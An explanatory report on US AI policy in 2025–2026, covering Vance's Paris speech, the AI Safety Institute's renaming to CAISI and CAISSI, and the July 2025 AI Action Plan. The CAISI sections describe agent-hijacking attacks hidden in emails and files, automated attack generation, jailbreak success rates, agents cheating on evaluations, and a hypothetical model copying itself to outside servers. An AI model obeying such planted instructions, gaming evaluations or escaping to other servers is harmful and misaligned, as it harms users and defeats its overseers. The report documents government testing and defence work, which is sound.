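His second priority was to avoid excessive regulation, which he said could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He credited America's lead to its open regulatory environment, and predicted that the United States would receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion he expected the world to spend on AI in 2028. He criticized the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data. The EU's AI Act, which was due to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models that August, would have fit his argument better, since neither of the laws he named is a safety rule for frontier models.

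Vance's third priority was that AI "must remain free from ideological bias". He mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised the administration would ensure that American systems were free of such bias and never restricted citizens' speech. This promise fits awkwardly with his second priority, because a government can ensure something about a private company's product only by putting pressure on the company, and Vance did not say what kind of pressure the administration would use.

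Finally, he promised growth that favored workers. He said that AI would make people more productive and would never replace human beings, and that schools would teach students to supervise and work with AI tools. He guaranteed workers "a seat at the table" in all major federal policy decisions. He did not give evidence for his forecast about jobs or offer a plan in case it was wrong.

### What he left of safety

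Vance's statement that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" drew the most attention. Near the end of the speech, however, he said this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". He asked his audience to focus on opportunity for now.

Vance did not say which concerns should remain, who should be responsible for them, or whether the government should keep testing models. The dangers he described in detail came from people. Authoritarian governments might steal AI, use it for surveillance and propaganda, or build it into other countries' infrastructure. He also compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, saying both are dangerous in the wrong hands but useful in the right ones.

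Vance's comparison of AI to a sabre excludes the risk that models might evade human control, which Biden's order had also covered, because a sabre does nothing unless someone picks it up. The comparison also barely addresses the case of an American company that releases a dangerous model by mistake. Vance could consistently have supported reports on biological weapons and hacking, since those risks involve AI in the wrong hands, but he did not mention them.

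### Do incumbents ask for safety rules to keep out competitors?

Vance said that companies that already had an advantage in the market were very often the ones demanding the most aggressive regulation. When a "massive incumbent" asked for safety rules, he argued, governments ought to ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

Economists use the term regulatory capture for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers could both support a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the ban closed the legal shops. In Vance's account, sincere safety campaigners could be the Baptists and large AI companies the bootleggers.

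This argument counts against a particular safety rule only if large developers want the rule, it burdens their smaller rivals more, and the damage to competition outweighs the safety gained.

Vance had good evidence from 2023 that large AI companies were asking for regulation. In May of that year, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models. But IBM saw no need for a new agency, and Google preferred to rely on existing regulators.

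By 2024 the evidence pointed the other way. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, although it was much milder than licensing. Anthropic, a younger company, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI, supported it. In Paris, Altman, the most prominent incumbent at the summit, asked for roughly what Vance wanted, telling Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, Associated Press).

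A defender of Vance could answer that companies want rules that shut out rivals and oppose rules that expose them to lawsuits. That would make OpenAI's position consistent, since a federal licence might have protected it, while SB 1047 mostly added obligations. This is plausible, but it means officials can learn little from a company's support or opposition until they look at what the rule does. Vance's question is just as useful when an incumbent asks for no regulation.

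A fixed compliance cost weighs more on a small firm than on a large one. A $2 million safety evaluation would take 10% of a start-up's $20 million budget but 0.02% of a company's $10 billion budget. Vance's example was the GDPR, which he said left smaller firms with endless legal costs and led some companies to block European users altogether.

Research gives him some support. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites' use of outside technology vendors fell by 15 percent for EU users in the week after GDPR enforcement began. Websites tended to keep the biggest vendors, so the vendor market became 17 percent more concentrated. Both effects had largely faded by the end of 2018, though they lasted longer in advertising.

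The GDPR, however, applies to companies of all sizes, whereas Biden's reporting requirement applied only to developers above its compute thresholds. SB 1047 covered new models only if they cost more than $100 million to train. The "startups and the grad students" whom Vance promised to protect would have had nothing to file under Biden's requirement or SB 1047.

Thresholds don't entirely solve the problem. Suppose two companies each want to release a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, which puts both over the threshold. One already sells an older model. The other has $500 million in the bank, no product yet and costs of $40 million a month. If a licensing office takes 90 days to decide, the first company keeps earning money from its older model while the second spends $120 million, nearly a quarter of its cash.

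With a reporting requirement, the challenger could release its model without waiting, and the paperwork would cost a tiny fraction of its cash.

Licensing could also hurt small firms that never train a large model. Many start-ups build products on open-weight models that bigger companies give away. If officials barred a company from publishing its weights, those start-ups would have to pay for access to a closed model, perhaps from an incumbent.

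Vance's argument is fairly strong against licensing, and becomes stronger the longer officials take to decide. It is weak against reporting requirements, the only binding duty Trump had removed from frontier developers. Vance spoke of "safety regulation" in general and did not distinguish between the two.

Vance did not address the possibility that a rule could benefit both the public and incumbent companies. The cost of drug trials helps large pharmaceutical companies by keeping out small ones, but patients still benefit from the trials. A company's motive for supporting a rule is a good reason to read the rule carefully, but it doesn't show whether the rule works.

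In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Jeni Tennison of the British non-profit Connected by Data called the speech "confused" because Vance championed new competitors and a voice for workers while attacking regulation, which she thought both needed. Antitrust law is an obvious example of regulation that helps new competitors. The Paris declaration that the United States refused to sign listed avoiding market concentration among its priorities.

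Vance's administration later used a similar argument about small firms to oppose state AI laws. Vance returned to the argument in September 2026, when several developers were again asking for regulation. He told reporters that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), though he also said the government wanted to "regulate smartly". Two days later, The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation* quoted him as saying on the *All-In* podcast that Amodei was earnest and that his position was "not about regulatory capture". Vance now argued that companies that believed they were building something dangerous should stop, or give others the tools to defend themselves.

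This is a better argument against a sincere opponent, but it abandons the argument Vance made in Paris. It also relies on each company to stop voluntarily, while its competitors may continue.

Others still suspected regulatory capture. At the end of November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block the training or release of models with unacceptable risks, after tests by agencies or by organizations they had licensed. A hostile column, HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), claimed that the likely evaluators had financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Compute thresholds would not address that complaint, because it concerns who runs the tests. Government testers would address it better, if the agency could hire enough people from outside the companies.

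### Why two governments refused to sign

The summit ended with a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. CSIS counted 61 signatories, including China. They pledged to widen access to AI, make it safe and trustworthy, limit its environmental impact and cooperate on governance. Their few concrete plans included a platform for public interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The statement would not have imposed any obligations on American developers.

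The United States did not immediately explain why it refused to sign the summit declaration, according to Reuters. CSIS says the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That explanation would fit Vance's speech and Trump's domestic orders, but it is second-hand.

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but a spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security, the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. Judging by their stated reasons, Britain wanted the declaration to say more about security risks, while the United States wanted it to say less about social risks.

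Many observers doubted the British government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what in the text the government objected to. Britain was also trying to avoid American tariffs. Downing Street denied following Washington, and Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* argues that the government's change of direction on AI had domestic causes. Both explanations could be true, since a government that already wanted AI to drive economic growth would have had little reason to offend Washington over a statement with no legal force.

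### Reactions

The R Street Institute praised Vance for rejecting regulation based on precaution and said he had completed a one-month correction of American policy that began with the revocation of Biden's order.

European leaders defended AI regulation but promised to reduce it. Macron said that AI needed rules to move forward. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke immediately after Vance, who did not stay to listen. She said that AI had to be safe and trusted by the public, but also promised to cut red tape. The same day, the Commission adopted a work program that listed its proposed AI liability directive for withdrawal. Officials had drafted the program before Vance spoke, so his speech can't have caused the decision. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) noted that Europe already appeared to be reconsidering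 strict rules.

People who worked on safety were mostly disappointed with the summit. Amodei called it a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was too vague, so some of the declaration's opponents wanted far more regulation than Vance did. A week before the summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred contributors had published the first *International AI Safety Report*. The report had little visible effect on the leaders' speeches, and the risk of losing control of AI came up mainly at side events.

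Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected to the claim that regulation stifles innovation. She asked who gained when nobody had to explain why an AI system had dismissed a worker or rejected a student. Biden's reporting requirement had never covered these ordinary uses of AI. People on both sides used the word "regulation" for privacy law, content moderation, anti-discrimination rules and controls on frontier models, and switched freely between these meanings.

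### What changed and what Vance only signalled

In Paris, Vance told companies to expect an AI action plan that avoided an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". He announced no new order or rule. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, started the review of what agencies had done under it, and asked for the action plan. The White House was collecting public comments on the plan until March 15, according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025).

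By refusing to sign, the United States rejected a joint position of the kind it had accepted at Bletchley Park and Seoul, though the refusal had no legal effect. The administration kept to this approach at the next summit, in India in February 2026, where Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

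Vance warned other governments that America "cannot and will not accept" tighter foreign rules on its technology companies. Ten days later, on February 21, Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American companies.

The speech did not change the US government's testing of frontier models. Vance did not mention the US AI Safety Institute, which still had its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But rumors were circulating in Paris that the institute would drop "safety" from its name, and days after the summit Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

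## What changed when the AI Safety Institute was renamed?

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the rumor in Paris, announcing that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the fall of 2026 it was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Under all three names, the staff kept their most important job of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities with the developers' consent, but they never had the power to block a release. Lutnick gave them new work on Chinese models and foreign regulation, and his list omitted civil rights and the risk of models acting on their own. The larger changes came in 2026, when the center lost two directors in three months and published less.

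### The institute before 2025

The Biden administration set up the institute inside NIST in November 2023 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was an economic adviser to Biden who had helped draft Executive Order 14110 (Boak, *Biden administration names a director of the new AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The senior staff who joined in April 2024 included Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's work on language model alignment, which means making models do what people intend (FedScoop, *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*). More than 200 companies, universities, unions and nonprofits had joined a consortium to help with the research.

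Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute in its first year, about a tenth of what Sam Altman said it cost to train GPT-4.

On August 29, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results within a month of each release. OpenAI's o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model they had tested. The American testers also publicly reported that they got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

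No law established the institute, and the two bills that would have done so never got a floor vote. One was the Senate's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. The other was Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which the House science committee approved in September 2024. Obernolte, a Republican, wanted to call the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. He proposed this name without "safety" before the election, and Democrats on the committee accepted it. In October, more than 60 companies and organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to pass a bill before the end of the year.

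Because Congress did not act, Lutnick could rename the institute and rewrite its tasks with a press release.

### From January to May 2025

Kelly left in early February, days before the Paris summit, and the administration did not include the institute in its delegation. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are in their first year or two in the job. In March it reportedly dismissed 73. Neither figure shows how many people the institute lost, but it would have had an unusually high share of recent hires because it was little more than a year old.

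In March the magazine *Wired* reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised research agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, along with work on labelling AI-generated content. It now asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness. Trump had used almost the same words in Executive Order 14179. *Wired* could say precisely how the agreement changed, but it is much harder to know how far the members changed their research.

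In late May, the administration was still using the word "safety". At an awards ceremony on May 27, Lutnick said that companies wanted somewhere to ask, "Is this a safe model?" He added that the government was "not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that kept the word. An early draft of the press release gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities as before. By June 3, the name had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which left out "safety".

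### What Lutnick kept, added and left out

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick claimed that national security had long served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This describes the institute poorly, since it wrote only voluntary guidelines and had no power to regulate or censor anyone.

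The six tasks he then listed were much closer to the institute's existing work:

| Area of work | AI Safety Institute in 2024 | Lutnick's list for CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Yes | Yes |
| Joint work with defense, energy and intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes |
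| Tests of whether models act maliciously on their own | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Risks to individual rights | Part of its stated mission | Not mentioned |
| Abilities, adoption and hidden flaws of foreign AI systems | Not a main task | Yes |
| Foreign regulation | Worked with other countries on shared testing methods | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules for American technology |

Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had asked for tests in those areas, and also for tests of whether models could carry out malicious acts autonomously or automate the building of other dangerous models. Lutnick did not forbid these additional tests, and "such as" leaves room for them. But "demonstrable" favors risks that people can already measure, and in 2025 experts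 found loss of control over AI the hardest risk to demonstrate.

Suppose the company from the earlier sections has signed a testing agreement. If its model gives a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen, evaluators working from either list would look for this and tell the company privately. If the model's main danger is that it copies itself to outside servers when it can, evaluators working from Biden's memorandum would have an explicit reason to test for that, while those working only from Lutnick's list would first have to decide that the risk was demonstrable.

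The new task of resisting foreign regulation suits a trade negotiator better than a testing laboratory. The center has to persuade other governments that its measurements are neutral, which is harder if it also represents American companies against those governments' rules. It nevertheless kept working with its foreign counterparts through the network of national AI safety institutes that the United States had convened in San Francisco in November 2024. By early 2026 the network had also dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

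### What the center tested

The center kept testing American models, though mostly out of public view. NIST (2026) described the center's agreements with frontier developers in slides for an advisory committee in March 2026. The agreements gave staff privileged access to models before and after release and let them share results confidentially so that a company could improve its safeguards. The companies also waived their terms of service, which normally forbid users to probe for security flaws or to jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards).

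Much of this work concerned agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as an email with a line telling it to forward its user's files to a stranger. In experiments published in January 2025, just before Trump took office, the institute designed new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the success rate of hijacking an agent running on that model from 11 percent to 81 percent.

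Under its new name, the center built on these experiments. Staff made an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files written by language models. They then automated the attacks with a program that generates many hidden instructions, keeps the ones that work best, varies them and tries again. This lets staff measure how much effort it takes to break each model. According to the slides, ordinary security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts.

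In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the center's staff had found two new vulnerabilities while testing ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with a hijacking attack, the staff succeeded about half the time in taking remote control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is the company's own account of a success, but it had little reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product.

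The center published its best-known evaluation on September 30, 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek with American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Its main findings were:

- The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
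- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions.
- With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.

The hijacking result is the most useful for a business choosing a model, because an attacker can exploit the weakness without the business doing anything wrong. The jailbreak result is less informative about determined criminals, who can download an open-weight model from any country and train its safeguards away. Lutnick used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The center had good technical grounds for much of that warning, but its choice of subject also served the administration's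 trade policy.

The center evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. In July, it and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits or carry out offensive operations. All the evaluations of individual models listed in NIST's 2026 news concern Chinese developers. In 2024, the institute published reports on Anthropic and OpenAI.

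The staff kept working on the problem of uncontrolled models, although it was not on Lutnick's list. They published research on how agents try to cheat on evaluations, and later a guide to preparing for incidents during training and testing.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, but replaced him after four days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department said it picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. It gave no specific reason. In an August letter to Lutnick, the California Democrat Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Burns was "ousted" and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

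His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for less than a month, became acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), but had not done so by early November.

The center also began to publish less. On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the center, a week after Trump gave the National Security Agency and other bodies a leading role in testing models' cyber abilities. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited the report when he asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's new role but argued that open findings help American researchers and steer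 businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

The center seems to have kept publishing some security findings on Chinese models while withholding others. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, and NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the *Journal*'s report. But Khanna complained that recent evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to study both.

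### From CAISI to CAISSI

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, websites and policy documents. He had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that the order defined the new term to cover the same technologies that the old one covered in law. But researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that outperform people at almost everything, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out.

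The center changed its name to CAISSI within weeks of Trump's order, which gave it no new mandate. NIST's page for the center lists the same six tasks that Lutnick announced in 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Staff still sign voluntary agreements and focus on demonstrable risks. NIST had already dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in May, renaming it the NIST AI Consortium and shifting its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

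A change in who supervised the center may matter more than its new name. In November 2026, two former officials told a reporter that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The claim relies on these two sources, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, but it is consistent with the *Journal*'s report from June.

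Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Its budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received. Both could happen, since a better-funded center could run more tests while the public learned less about the results.

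### Did the mission change?

When Lutnick announced the change, several observers saw it as mainly a new label. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* called the body's primary role "more or less the same". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group had campaigned for Congress to make the institute permanent, so it had reason to be relieved that the Trump administration hadn't closed it.

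Paulo Carvao (2025) disagreed in an opinion piece that the Harvard Kennedy School republished in part, describing a pivot from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public toward innovation, speed and global competition. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, by Serena Oduro (2025), a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, focused on whom the center served. The old institute had a mission to work with universities and civil society as well as companies, while Lutnick described the new center as "industry's primary point of contact" in government.

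Oduro also showed that the narrowing had started under Biden. At NIST's first workshop for the institute, in November 2023, the organizers proposed a working group on society and technology. She asked them to have every group consider problems such as discrimination. NIST did not do this, and turned the society group into one on safety and security. Lutnick was therefore not solely responsible for moving the institute away from social harms.

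Very little changed in June 2025 for a developer with a testing agreement, since the same body ran much the same tests. But the center's practice since then supports Carvao and Oduro more than the first reactions did. In 2024 the institute published its findings on Claude and o1. By 2026 the center's published evaluations of individual models dealt with Chinese models, and the White House reportedly influenced what the center published.

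Obernolte has tried again to write the center into law. The House science committee advanced his new bill on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also authorize the center's funding, and a future Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish the center without Congress.

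## What did the AI Action Plan of July 2025 do about AI risk?

On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute to CAISI, the White House published its AI Action Plan. In it, the White House told CAISI and other agencies to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, support research on understanding and controlling AI, and prepare for AI failures. It also called for stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

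The plan placed no duty on AI developers. It has no licensing rule or mandatory test, and it does not replace Biden's reporting requirement. The White House also wanted to remove rules, but by July 2025 very little federal regulation of frontier models was left.

### What the companies asked for

Trump had ordered the plan in January in Executive Order 14179. On February 6 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the plan was meant to enhance American dominance in AI and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. Companies, universities, advocacy groups and private citizens replied by the March 15 deadline, and NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, a web page from the federal office that collected the replies, contains 10,068 of them.

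OpenAI (2025) proposed a single "front door" to the federal government, perhaps a reworked AI Safety Institute, where companies could have their models tested "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participating companies would be protected from liability and from state rules on frontier model security, such as California's vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could displace state law. The proposal would have favored developers, since they would have escaped binding state rules by agreeing to tests that could not stop a release.

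Google also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. But it wanted the government to be able to test, on a voluntary basis, whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. It suggested that each developer's home government do the testing and that other countries accept the results, so that companies would not face a new test in every market.

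Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders had campaigned against Biden's order, opposed all rules on model development. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, argued that the government should treat AI as it treats computers, by punishing people who use them to hurt someone rather than dictating how to build them. They warned that even reporting requirements could threaten start-ups with no lawyer on staff, though Biden's compute thresholds had already exempted nearly all such companies.

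The analogy works well for fraud or discrimination, where a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim, but less well for a biological attack, where punishment does little for the victims and the attacker may not care about it.

Of the four, only Anthropic raised the possibility of mandatory testing. Anthropic (2025) wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". It asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute and its agreements with companies so that the government would be able to gather that evidence. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It had also found that DeepSeek's R1 answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even openly malicious ones.

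The three developers disagreed about the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce had not yet dropped. OpenAI wanted to keep its three tiers of countries, move more countries into the top tier and abolish the caps on chips. Anthropic wanted to tighten the rule by lowering the number of chips that middle-tier countries could buy without a licence, and it supported export restrictions on certain model weights. Google thought the rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers.

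### Altman before the Senate, two years later

On May 8, 2025, Sam Altman returned to the Senate for the first time since 2023, when his "number one" recommendation was to create a licensing agency (GigaLaw, *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*). He now said that requiring prior government approval for models would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025).

By his own account in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, had asked all four witnesses about adopting an "EU-style heavy-handed regulatory approach", and all four called it disastrous. His wording made it easy to agree with him, since few executives would defend a policy described that way. The comparison was also misleading, because the EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release.

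Altman told Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that some policy was good. He also preferred one light-touch federal framework to 50 sets of state rules, according to PBS News' *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing* (2025). But he was less supportive than the other witnesses, even of voluntary standards. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Maria Cantwell asks whether the industry needs NIST's help to develop standards. The heads of the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave and the president of Microsoft all said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

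In 2023, Altman wanted licences only for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for the models of the day. In its March submission, OpenAI described the American AI industry as approaching AGI, so by the company's own account, his condition was closer to being met when he dropped the idea.

His testimony does not reveal whether he had changed his mind or adapted to a different audience. Republicans now controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and DeepSeek had shown how close a Chinese competitor was. Either way, the industry's best-known advocate of licensing had abandoned the idea before the White House finished its plan, so officials did not have to overrule him.

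### The rules the White House wanted to remove

Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, signed The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which said that Biden's Executive Order 14110 had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This was a better argument than the January claim that the order was already stifling companies.

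The section on red tape contains five recommendations. Two concern state laws and include a threat to withhold some federal funds from states with burdensome AI rules. The other three concern the federal government:

- OSTP would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would work with every agency to revise or repeal rules, guidance and agreements that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment".
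- Officials would review the investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun under Biden, along with all its final orders and settlements, and seek to change or cancel those that unduly burdened AI innovation.

The first two had little to do with frontier models. The only federal rule written specifically for those models was the AI Diffusion Rule, and Commerce had already stopped enforcing it. Companies that use AI in medicine or finance had more to gain, because regulators in those fields already have many rules.

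The FTC review mattered because the commission enforces the laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, which apply to AI companies as to any other. In December 2024 it completed a settlement with Rytr, a small company whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. The commission argued that this gave people the means to deceive shoppers with fake reviews, and it barred Rytr from selling such a service. On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled the order, citing the Action Plan. It said the original complaint had not met the legal requirements, and that a service is not illegal just because someone could misuse it.

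The case was small, and the old order was open to criticism because the commission had not shown that Rytr's users posted the fake reviews. But the principle could also affect frontier AI developers. If a model helps criminals, one of the few ways existing consumer law might apply to its developer is through the argument that a company is responsible for supplying a tool that others will probably misuse.

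The White House also told NIST to remove all references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide that helps organizations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The edit would not have affected the framework's advice on security or reliability. A company following the new version would have had less reason to look for discrimination or false content, though it could still have done so.

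### Tests, research, DNA orders and incidents

The plan contains far more recommendations about risk than about red tape. Its sections on national security tests, the wider science of evaluation, research on controlling AI, biosecurity and incident response contain 18 recommendations. That count overstates the plan's work on risk a little, because some recommendations only call for meetings or guidelines, and one appears twice, word for word.

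Under the plan, CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The named risks were cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The list is longer than the one Lutnick gave in June, but it still omits models that act dangerously on their own.

The White House justified the tests partly by America's lead over other countries, saying that dangerous abilities found in American models were "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". On this reasoning, the tests were mainly meant to give early warning about China's next models, rather than to protect the public from an American company's mistakes. The same tests can do both, but an agency trying to protect the public would also want to know whether the company had fixed any problem they found, which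 early warning doesn't require.

CAISI would also check models from adversary countries for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system) and other malicious behavior.

**Interpretability, control and robustness.** The White House acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It told the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to launch a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on AI interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Control research develops ways to keep an AI system within limits even if it behaves badly, for example by having a second system check its actions. Robustness is the ability to withstand inputs designed to make the system fail.

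These are central topics in AI safety research, so their appearance in the plan surprised people. But the White House justified funding them on military grounds, saying that an unpredictable model is hard to use in defense "or other applications where lives are at stake". The plan did not discuss the possibility that a future system might resist its operators, although a researcher worried about that would want much the same research.

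**Synthetic DNA.** Someone who wants to make a virus may not need a sample of it, because companies build pieces of DNA to order. Careful suppliers compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. The White House wanted every institution that receives federal research money to use only suppliers that do both. It asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" by suppliers. OSTP would also help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, since a person whom one company turns away can try another.

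The plan's toughest measure on risk applies to biology laboratories, but privately funded buyers could still order from suppliers that do not screen.

**Incident response.** The White House told NIST, CAISI and other agencies to add AI to the standards and playbooks that emergency teams follow after a cyberattack. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a center where operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could share information about threats to AI systems. Officials would encourage sharing of known weaknesses, but companies would not have to report incidents, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would require them to.

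### A plan that binds no developer

The AI Action Plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies. It changed no regulation by itself and came with no funding, which only Congress can provide. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery described the plan's contents as "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*.

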